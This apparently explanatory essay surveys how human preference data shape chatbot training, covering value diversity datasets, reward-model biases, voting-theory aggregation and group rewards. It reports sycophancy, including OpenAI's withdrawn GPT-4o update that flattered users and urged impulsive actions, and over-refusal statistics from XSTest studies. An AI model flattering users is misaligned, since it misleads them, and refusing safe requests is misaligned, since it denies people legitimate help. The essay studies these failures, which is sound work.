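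### 15,000 people and 21 models

Community Alignment, the dataset with the sustainability result, comes from a project at Meta. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) first tested whether ordinary model answers differ enough to reveal people's values. The polling company YouGov recruited their 15,000 participants, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

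The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing, and showed each participant 20 of them. For each request, participants chose among four answers in their own language. Two represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer.

The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. A secular or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. Each person's score was the average of the answers they chose, excluding default Llama answers.

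In all five countries, people's scores centred near 0.5 but varied widely. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. In French, Italian and Portuguese the tendency was weaker, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions, so it doesn't mean that people would like only 41% of the models' answers.

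Some of the variation among people could also be chance. If the questions were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension is based on at most about seven choices. People who picked among the three answers at random would average 0.5, but with seven choices, their scores would typically fall about 0.15 above or below that. They would therefore be spread across every side of both dimensions, as the participants were. Chance affects the models' scores less because they average over the whole set of questions. The contrast between varied people and uniform models is therefore less certain than it looks, although chance doesn't explain why the models all lean the same way.

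A more direct test checks whether annotators would see a traditional answer at all. Averaged across models, four separately written answers included at least one traditional answer in only 15% of cases, and at least one expressing survival values in 30%. Choosing words more randomly didn't reliably help, because four answers can differ in wording but take the same view. An annotator who wanted a religious answer would usually have had no way to choose one.

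### Making the answers differ

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to have one model write all four answers together, instructing it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model can then consider what it has already written, so one secular answer makes another less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. It raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer to 60%, and with at least one survival answer to 53%, although the instruction didn't mention either value.

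To test whether the new method helps training, the researchers made three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's opening messages. The first came from repeated sampling of one Llama model, the second was PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third came from the new method. GPT-4o then chose between answers according to whichever value the researchers wanted the model to learn. Models trained on either of the first two sets, using fine-tuning methods such as SFT and DPO, beat their starting model on that value only about as often as chance. Models trained on the third set beat it about 70–90% of the time.

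A machine that always favoured the same value made the choices in this experiment and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn from real annotators, who are less consistent. But because the judge was the same for all three sets, the experiment is good evidence that the candidate answers can prevent a model from learning a preference. It also suggests that recruiting more diverse annotators isn't enough by itself, since even a perfectly consistent annotator with traditional values could teach these models little by choosing among the usual answers.

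For the published dataset, Meta recruited a separate group of 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. They made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, and explained 44% of their choices in writing. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same answers. In the first turn of a conversation, three of the four answers came from the new method and the other was a default Llama answer.

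The method has its own bias, because the range of answers depends on what one Llama model produces when asked for diverse values. A "traditional" answer about caring for a mother might resemble an outsider's idea of a traditional family. The sustainability result also suggests that a model that has to display diverse values may bring them up where they're irrelevant. Annotators who reject an answer for that reason then appear to reject the value itself.

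Movva and colleagues compared how answers varied in Community Alignment and PRISM, whose annotators had similar instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content. For the daughter's request, variety like PRISM's might give annotators a choice between a refusal and a guide to crushing tablets. Variety like Community Alignment's might let them choose between the guide and an answer that begins with the mother's wishes, and they would need that comparison to express a view on consent.

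### What people ask for in their own words

Asking people directly is another way to find out what comparisons miss. Before their conversations, PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave, whatever the task. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these answers using a list of values adapted from earlier research. Truthfulness was the most common value, at 49%, followed by a category combining helpfulness, friendship and love, at 23%.

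People meant different things by truthfulness. Most just asked for facts or accuracy. Of those who said more, some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide, some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned science or peer review. Others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular, or objected to political correctness. A model can satisfy all these wishes on many questions, such as the boiling point of water, but they conflict when experts mostly agree and a large part of the public disagrees with them. In one conversation, a participant dismissed factually correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

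Other wishes conflicted. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 didn't, and 22 had mixed or unclear views. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 106 were in favour and 38 against. A model with one default can't satisfy both sides, however well its developer measures their preferences.

The percentages look more precise than the categories behind them. One researcher coded all the responses and a second coded a 10% sample, and their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.49. The responses averaged 40 words, so people wrote down what came to mind, and someone who didn't mention justice may still care about it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people may leave out what they take for granted.

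They also found that people attach conditions to their wishes, such as avoiding abusive language unless the user asks for it. A reward model can learn such conditions from binary comparisons, although they argue otherwise, because preference data include the user's request. Annotators can favour rude answers when a user has asked for rudeness and polite ones otherwise. But the model needs comparisons from both situations, and a participant can state in one sentence a rule that might take many comparisons to convey.

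What people ask for can also differ from what they choose. The researchers fact-checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. In twelve, the answers made factual claims, and nine of those conversations contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are very few, but they aren't surprising, because a person who asks a question often can't tell which answer is correct and has to rely on what she can see, such as how thorough or confident the answer sounds.

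### Length, lists and jargon

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how much models that predict preferences rely on five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite it again to remove the feature. Comparing the two rewrites avoids confusing the effect of the feature with the effect of rewriting.

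Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four open reward models and three commercial models used as judges. On average, the models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed more than half the time. They matched the majority much more often on lists, which both people and the reward models tended to favor.

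Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They describe these as human choices, but the collection includes WildGuard data, whose labels came mostly from GPT-4, so some of the bias may have come from GPT-4 rather than from people.

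A slight imbalance in the data can become a stronger bias in the model. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. One reason may be that surface features are easier to detect in any conversation than the qualities they usually accompany, such as real expertise. But each pair was designed to isolate one feature, which may have made padding or jargon more obvious to the people in the test than it is in ordinary answers.

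A vague answer could be especially harmful in a case like the daughter's. She might read that medication in dementia raises many important issues, and that families should consider safety, dignity and communication. That answer names the right values but leaves out the danger of crushing some tablets and the option of asking her mother why she refuses the medication. A reward model that favours vague claims may score it above an answer that applies those values.

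In Anthropic's data, annotators tended to choose direct advice over clarifying questions and to reject answers that expressed uncertainty. Movva and colleagues suggest that a model may learn from this to avoid uncertainty altogether, when the annotators only wanted a helpful answer where one was possible. They cite earlier work in which training on this data made models more overconfident. By contrast, many of PRISM's participants asked for a model that admits when it isn't sure. These were different people, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone chose against their own stated wishes. But the choices in Anthropic's data do suggest that its annotators would be less likely to pick a good answer to the daughter, one that asks what her mother has said.

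### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Flattery is a harder case because people sometimes like it. In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the sycophantic answer about half the time. The reward models chose it at a similar or slightly lower rate, but the commercial models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. This difference between the judges and people matters more now that language models make many of the comparisons in preference data. A developer who replaces annotators with such a judge to save money could end up with data that favors flattery more than people do.

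The researchers also tried to repair the reward models by adding training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is rejected. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on jargon and vagueness, but disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already favored sycophantic answers somewhat less than people did, so the new examples moved them further from people's choices. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the developer wants to match people's choices or to give answers people would approve of on reflection.

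On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said its changes had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

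The buttons were probably not the only cause. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, including to memory and the use of fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account by repeating the training run.

Before the release, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But users liked the update in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of people, and OpenAI launched it. Those tests measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, whether people liked the answers at the time, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please users.

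A similar signal could easily reward the wrong response to the daughter. If she is exhausted and the model tells her she is a devoted carer who should trust her instincts, she may well press thumbs-up. Her mother, whom she cares for, can't rate the response. But OpenAI's explanation implies that its older reward signal had limited such behaviour, so flattery isn't an unavoidable result of training on people's judgments. It depends on which judgments the developer collects and how much weight it gives each kind.

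## How many people's judgments become one reward

A developer usually pools all its annotators' choices between answers and fits one reward model to them. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that all those choices reflect a single set of scores. Even if the annotators value different things, the fitted model gives each answer one score, and the fitting procedure determines how much each person's view counts.

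Suppose two answers to the daughter are the same, except that answer B adds a paragraph on tablets that become dangerous when crushed. For 80% of users the paragraph is clutter, so on a utility scale from 0 to 1, answer A is worth 0.1 to them and B is worth 0. The other 20% have a parent who takes such a tablet, so A is worth 0 to them and B is worth 0.9. The average utility is 0.08 for A and 0.18 for B. Nobody here makes a mistake, whereas the annotators in the example from Casper and colleagues overlooked an answer's merit.

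Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own utilities multiplied by β, which sets how closely their choices follow those utilities. At β = 10,

P(A over B) = 0.8·σ(1) + 0.2·σ(−9) ≈ 0.585

A wins about 58.5% of comparisons, so its reward is about 0.34 points higher. A developer who optimises fully for that reward gives everybody A, when average utility could have been 2.25 times as high. A KL penalty makes the loss smaller, but training still lowers average utility. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, average utility starts at 0.13. After training at λ = 0.5, the model gives A about two thirds of the time, and average utility falls to about 0.11.

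At β = 1 the result is different:

P(A over B) = 0.8·σ(0.1) + 0.2·σ(−0.9) ≈ 0.478

B now wins most comparisons and gets the higher reward, although nobody's utilities have changed.

### Why noisier choices reveal intensity

Less reliable choices lead to a better result here because, at a low β, how often people pick an answer depends on how much they care about it. At β = 1, someone with 0.9 at stake picks B 71% of the time, and someone with 0.5 at stake picks it 62% of the time. At β = 10, both pick it more than 99% of the time, so their choices barely show which of them has more at stake. The majority's slight preference for A also becomes much more visible, because they pick A 73% of the time instead of 52%.

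When βd is small, where d is the difference in utility between two answers, the logistic curve is nearly straight:

σ(βd) ≈ ½ + βd/4

Averaging this over many people gives ½ plus β/4 times the average difference in utility, so the answer with the higher average utility wins. As β rises, the curve flattens at both ends, and having even more at stake stops adding weight to a person's vote. In this example, the winner changes from B to A just below β = 5.

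Noise in annotators' choices helps show how strong their preferences are only if the noise depends on utility. An annotator who clicks at random reveals nothing about preference strength. A developer also needs more comparisons to detect a 52% preference than a 73% one.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that influences a choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. In the example above, the hidden context is which tablets a user's parent takes. It can also be an annotator's identity, a lapse in judgment, or, when a developer merges several datasets, the instructions an annotator followed.

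They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over another candidate:

BC(a) = average of P(a over b) across the other answers b

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the one in the data, since otherwise changing that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

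Suppose annotators compare three answers to the daughter. One explains how to crush the tablets, one sends her to a pharmacist and asks about her mother's reasons, and one refuses. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them in that order. The other 40% put the pharmacist first, the refusal second and the crushing instructions last. If everyone chooses according to their ranking, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against the others | Borda count |
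|---|---|---|
| Crushing instructions | 60% against the pharmacist, 60% against the refusal | 0.60 |
| Pharmacist | 40% against the crushing instructions, 100% against the refusal | 0.70 |
| Refusal | 40% against the crushing instructions, 0% against the pharmacist | 0.20 |

The reward model scores the pharmacist answer highest, even though 60% of annotators prefer the crushing instructions to it. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broadly acceptable answers over strongly supported ones. The winner tends to be a compromise that no group strongly objects to. This arguably suits a chatbot shared by millions of people, but critics of the rule have long complained that it rewards bland options.

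The result also depends on which answers are in the set. Without the refusal, which nobody ranks first, the crushing instructions win by 60% to 40%. They also win if the refusal stays but the set includes four near-identical versions of them, with a Borda count of 0.54 against 0.52 for the pharmacist. Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a natural problem for language models, which often produce the same answer in different words. The similarity that Zhang and colleagues found among model answers can therefore affect which answer wins, as well as which answers annotators see.

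Developers using the same annotators can also train their models towards different answers if one counts every vote and another records only the majority's choice on each pair. Many developers record only the majority's choice. Fitting a reward model to those labels ranks answers by Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each answer beats in a majority vote. The crushing instructions beat both rivals, so Copeland's rule puts them first.

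Annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour crushing instructions pretended to like the pharmacist answer least, its Borda count would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and their favourite would win. Most paid annotators have little reason to do this and rarely know how others will vote. An organised group rating answers to political questions might have both the motive and the information. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a proposed defence that fits separate reward models and takes their median, which reduces the gain from misreporting.

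### The students who need a Pell Grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduce the problem with a hypothetical example. A company builds a chatbot to help American high-school students apply to college, and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the customers have high incomes and prefer answers that don't mention it. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most students and badly hurts those who can't afford college without aid.

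If the company had asked customers how much each answer was worth to them and averaged the ratings, information about the grant would have scored higher. A Borda count uses only the percentile at which each person ranks an answer among the candidates. A poor student who depends entirely on the grant therefore adds no more to an answer's score by ranking it first than a rich student with a mild preference for advice about essays.

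A more representative sample of customers would not necessarily help, because low-income students might still be a minority with more at stake even if the sample matched the population exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a limit for when people always choose the answer they prefer, which is the extreme case of a high β. No method can then recover the order of average utilities in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons.

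Averaging utilities, however, gives the most influence to whoever feels most strongly, and the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rule that limits each person's influence gives poor students too little weight, but it also keeps a small group that would be furious at any fair description of a religion from having too much. Which of these effects matters more depends on the subject and cannot be determined from the comparisons.

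### A reward with a spread

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean m and a standard deviation s, and predicts choices with

P(a over b) = Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. A large s means that the answer's value seems to depend on something the model can't see. A second version divides the scale into fixed steps and gives each step a probability.

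They tested both on Anthropic's preference data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. A model that receives both sets without knowing which is which has a clear case of hidden context. The researchers then presented pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The results for the standard models and the second distributional version were:

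| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, judged by the average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, judged by the bottom 1% of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the bottom of the predicted range, which penalises an answer that looks excellent by one standard and terrible by another. When the researchers used the average score instead, the distributional model did worse than the standard one. The models could also detect the mixture of datasets without labels, because the share of variation in scores that the visible text explained fell from at least 0.53 for either dataset alone to 0.41 for the two combined.

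This caution suits dangerous requests better than the Pell Grant. In the 80/20 example, the worst outcome for either answer is a utility of 0, so judging by the bottom of the range gives no reason to choose B. A developer can use a wide range as a sign that people disagree about an answer and that somebody should look at it. The range can't reliably show how much each side has at stake, because the model still learns from comparisons. The tests also covered only reward models, so the table doesn't show how often a chatbot trained with them would give the harmful answer.

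### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad the loss can get when people choose with some noise, as in the 80/20 example. They measure it with

distortion = (best average utility that any permitted model could achieve) / (average utility of the trained model)

and take the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. The 80/20 example has a ratio of 2.25 at β = 10 if the developer trains the model to give only A.

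Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The proof uses a population whose choices look like coin tosses. At β = 10, suppose one answer among many is worth 1 to about 4.8% of people and nothing to the rest, while every other answer is worth 0.01 to the rest and nothing to the 4.8%. The small group's strong preference and the large group's weak one then cancel out, and every answer wins half its comparisons. The special answer is about five times as good on average, but a developer has no way to tell which one it is, even with unlimited data.

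RLHF can do worse than this limit. If the model can move any distance from its starting point, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β and at most the square of the expression above. DPO has the same bounds because it is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

Nash learning from human feedback does as well as any method can in the worst case. It treats training as a game between two models instead of giving answers scores. Both models answer the same request, and a randomly chosen person picks the better answer. The aim is to find a model that no permitted rival would beat on average.

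Nash learning can handle preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose a third of people rank three answers a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the last third rank them c, a, b. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. A reward model gives all three the same score, which correctly shows that there is no overall favourite but hides the cycle. Nash learning also treats the answers equally, producing each one a third of the time, because a model that favoured any one answer would lose to a model that favoured the answer most people prefer to it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, under general preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Real annotators share many preferences, so cycles may be much rarer in practice.

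| β | Lowest worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee (Nash learning achieves it) | Upper limit for RLHF without a restriction on movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| About 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6 as a plausible value, which would mean that a person picks the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time. In the 80/20 example, B would still win, but with only 50.6% of the comparisons.

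Nash learning's better guarantee doesn't mean a better answer in every case. With only two candidates, it chooses whichever wins more often, so at β = 10 it also gives everybody the short answer A. Among the three answers to the daughter, it chooses the crushing instructions, because a majority prefers them to each alternative.

### When the comparisons don't match the model

Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β when there is a limit on how far training may move the model. This setting is closer to how developers use RLHF.

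The example has three possible answers. Most comparisons involve answer c, which the starting model almost never gives, so training mainly determines whether the model gives a or b. Most people slightly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority strongly prefers b. The majority nearly always picks c over both a and b, so comparisons with c barely reflect its slight preference for a. They do reflect the minority's preference for b. As a result, the reward model scores b above a, and the trained model gives b almost every time, although a is far better on average.

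Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch, rather than disagreement itself, causes the exponential loss. Their co-author Nika Haghtalab was one of the three researchers behind the original result. They analysed a form of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly with β times B, where B limits the size of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model's output. If those frequencies match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. They conclude that diverse preferences among users are not usually enough to make RLHF break down.

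That is a strong reply to the claim that RLHF is exponentially bad, and it gives developers something to check. It also shows a drawback of one way to fix preference data. Zhang and colleagues made their candidate answers deliberately different so that annotators could express more of their values, but a model that rarely gives traditional answers will learn from comparisons full of them. Developers could reduce the mismatch by first using SFT to make those answers more common. Neither paper tests how large the mismatch is in a real training run.

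These bounds also depend on simplifying assumptions. Gölz and colleagues consider one request at a time and assume that the model can learn the best response to each separately. A real reward model generalises from one request to another, which might correct some errors and spread others. They also assume that utilities are comparable between people and that everyone has the same β. Most importantly, a worst case describes a population chosen to defeat the method, so it doesn't show how often real populations resemble it or how much a typical user loses. The actual loss could be 2% even when the distortion limit is 5.5. And because distortion measures only the average, it can be low even when a minority is treated badly.

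### How many acceptable answers people recognise

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for lost disagreement in actual judgments. They chose Malaysia because its people differ in ethnicity, religion, language and region, and often have good reasons to answer the same question differently. For instance, some may date the country's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

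The researchers had a language model write requests based on recurring topics in Malaysian online discussions, and three models answered each request. For each request, three participants marked every answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. The analysis covers 20 participants and 107 requests. For 85 requests (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted two or more of the same answers. A method that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the other accepted answers, which the researchers call the hidden consensus.

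The 79% figure alone can't distinguish several valid points of view from a general willingness to say yes. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted answers independently at random at that rate, about 80% of the requests would still have had two or more answers with majority support.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence that their judgments were meaningful. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. The researchers also found no sign that people who accepted more answers chose less popular ones. But they selected their examples by hand, and they acknowledge that the sample is far too small to estimate how common such cases are in Malaysia.

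Chua and colleagues also describe a harsher form of aggregation than RLHF normally uses. If people find two answers equally acceptable, their forced choices split about evenly, and a reward model gives both answers similar scores. The trained model then keeps giving both in roughly the same proportions as the starting model did. An acceptable answer disappears only if small differences in score combine with strong optimisation. The study's account of which answers won is also fragile, because 44 of the 107 requests had no single most accepted answer and needed an arbitrary tie-break.

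Pooling does more damage when different groups accept different answers. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that the paper cites, 49% of respondents nationally supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A single reward fitted to the national sample would show almost no preference either way, so it would describe neither group.

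Chua and colleagues propose that training should preserve the whole set of valid answers instead of choosing one, but they don't supply a method. This is easy for the independence question, because one answer can explain both dates. The daughter could likewise get an answer that offers safe alternatives and raises the question of her mother's consent. It is harder when the acceptable answers exclude each other, because a model can't both give and withhold instructions for crushing the tablets. Chua and colleagues also count an answer as valid if it is acceptable from a legitimate point of view, regardless of how many people choose it, which leaves open who decides what is legitimate.

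### Where one average is good enough

People agree on much of what they want from a chatbot, such as the correct boiling point, code that runs, and a letter without mistakes. Halpern and colleagues note that pooled reward models have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree, and the theory is consistent with this. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, pooled comparisons rank answers by average utility when people vary around that average in the same random way for every answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* cites a related result that pooled RLHF departs from the average of individual choice probabilities by an amount that depends on how widely preferences vary.

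Pooling also has practical advantages, because combining many judgments reduces random error and a developer doesn't have to ask who its users are or divide its data into small groups. This is a good defence of pooling for most requests, but a weak one for the daughter's question. People's judgments of her question differ systematically from the average, and adding annotators doesn't remove those differences. Some people have a parent taking a dangerous tablet and others don't, and some think that deceiving a parent is sometimes kind while others think it never is.

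A developer could therefore pool judgments by default and look for requests where pooling fails. One warning sign is a distributional reward model that predicts a wide spread of rewards. Asking the same people to judge again can help separate real disagreement from the unsettled opinions that concern Ghafouri and colleagues. Where the disagreement is real, the developer needs something other than a single average.

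### Rewards for groups

One alternative is to learn a separate reward for each group and then combine them. MaxMin-RLHF, one of several such methods that Gölz and colleagues review, trains the model to do as well as possible for the group that fares worst. In the 80/20 example, a single model meets this aim by giving A 90% of the time, which gives each group a utility of 0.09. The average utility is then half of what always giving B would achieve, and the people with dangerous tablets rarely see the warning.

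If a model is told who is asking, it can give A to the 80% and B to the 20%. The average utility is then 0.26, higher than any single answer can achieve. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for this that also works when people belong to several groups, such as older people and parents. The method keeps a set of answer probabilities for each group and answers each user from a weighted mixture of their groups' probabilities. Each person needs to make only one comparison, after which the method updates the probabilities for that person's groups.

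The method extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group at once. For a group whose members share a favourite answer, distortion approaches 1 as data accumulate, provided the model may move far enough from its starting point. Adding more groups adds little to the number of comparisons needed, but small groups increase it a lot. A developer needs roughly ten times as many comparisons in total to get the same accuracy for a group with 1% of users as for one with 10%.

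The researchers tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned the ratings into simulated choices, one per person, and used the original ratings of people left out of training to measure how well each method served six overlapping groups. In the main test everyone always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so the theory gave no guarantee at all. The average distortion for the worst-served group was:

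| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Group-aware method | 1.08 |
| Untrained, equal mixture of the coffees | 1.12 |
| Same method without group information | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Both methods that ignored groups raised average utility across the whole population, but they served their worst-off group less well than no training did. Still, a distortion of 1.28 is far below what the worst-case results allow. In a second test, a language model playing sixteen characters rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the group-aware method again did better than Nash learning, at 1.07 against 1.36.

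Coffee is a convenient subject because it affects only the person who drinks it, and that person can say how much they like it. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups by judgment after some exposure to the data, and they call both studies exploratory. Their method requires the developer to know which groups a user belongs to, both in training and when the chatbot answers. To include a group for dementia carers, someone would have to think of it, and users would have to disclose that they belong to it. Sorting people by religion or ethnicity instead might give a user the answer that others in her group prefer, even when she would have chosen differently.

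### Rewards for individuals

A personal reward model goes further and is trained to predict what each user prefers. This avoids treating people as typical members of a group, but a single user provides few comparisons, so the model usually has to infer what type of person she is from other people's choices.

Pairwise choices are a weak basis for identifying the types of people who made them. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. If each person makes one comparison, the data look the same for both populations, because every answer wins half the time. Asking people to rank all three answers would reveal the difference, because nobody in the first population puts b first, while a third of the second population does. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general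 result that, when annotators differ, a developer needs rankings of three or more answers to identify the types of people behind the choices. Collecting these rankings takes more of the annotators' time, though annotators for the published Community Alignment dataset already saw four answers at once.

Personal rewards also make a model more likely to learn the wrong lesson from a user's approval. If a user prefers answers that agree with her, a model fitted to her choices alone will learn to agree with her, because there are no judgments from other people to offset that preference.

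Group and personal rewards are both meant to improve answers for the people who receive them. That is the right aim for the Pell Grant question, because the students who need the information are the ones asking. But the daughter's mother never uses the chatbot or compares answers, so she isn't in any group whose utility the method protects. A personal reward model might learn that the daughter likes brisk, practical help, making the chatbot more likely to give her the crushing instructions. To give the mother any weight, a developer needs annotators who judge the answer with her interests in mind, or a rule that applies whatever the daughter prefers.

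## Using context and generalising to new situations

A model is sensitive to context when its answers respond to facts that change what is right and ignore facts that don't. The best answer to the daughter changes if her mother takes a slow-release tablet, or if a doctor has found that her mother can no longer make decisions about treatment. It doesn't change if the daughter writes "Is it all right to" instead of "Can I". Preference data could make a model more likely to miss relevant facts or react to irrelevant ones, because a comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not which features of the request mattered.

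### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Over-refusal is a failure to take relevant facts into account. A model that refuses the daughter because her message looks like a poisoner's fails to use whatever distinguishes her request from his. Counting refusals of harmful requests can't reveal this failure, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) therefore combines 250 safe requests that look unsafe with 200 unsafe requests built on the same templates. For example, a question about how to kill a process on a computer might be paired with one about how to kill a colleague.

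A simple measure of how well a model distinguishes the two sets is

separation = (% of unsafe requests refused) − (% of safe requests refused)

This score is 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing, and 100 for a model that makes no mistakes. Two papers report XSTest results before and after changing a model. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tries to make refusals psychologically informed, using a prompt or SFT. *Safe Transformer* (2026) adds a "safety bit", an internal switch that the model sets to safe or unsafe for each request.

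| Model | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.2% | 59.0% | 45.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with the PsychoSafe prompt | 24.0% | 78.5% | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after PsychoSafe SFT | 3.6% | 17.0% | 13.4 |
| Safe Transformer's original model | 5.2% | 42.0% | 36.8 |
| Safe Transformer, setting its own safety bit | 68% | 99.5% | 31.5 |

The prompt made Qwen refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, although it also helped the model distinguish between them somewhat better. SFT made the model much more willing to answer both. The fine-tuned model had learned to refuse well in the domain of its training examples, but *PsychoSafe* suggests that it treated XSTest's unsafe requests as outside that domain. In this case the training didn't generalise even to requests that most people would recognise as harmful.

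The Safe Transformer result shows where such a mistake can occur. When the researchers set the bit to "safe" by hand, the model answered 95.2% of the safe requests and refused 39.0% of the unsafe ones, almost the same as the original model. With the bit on "unsafe", it refused everything. Its over-refusal therefore came from misclassifying requests, since it could still answer them. (A difference in percentages is a crude measure when one rate is close to 100%, so the small fall in separation means little.)

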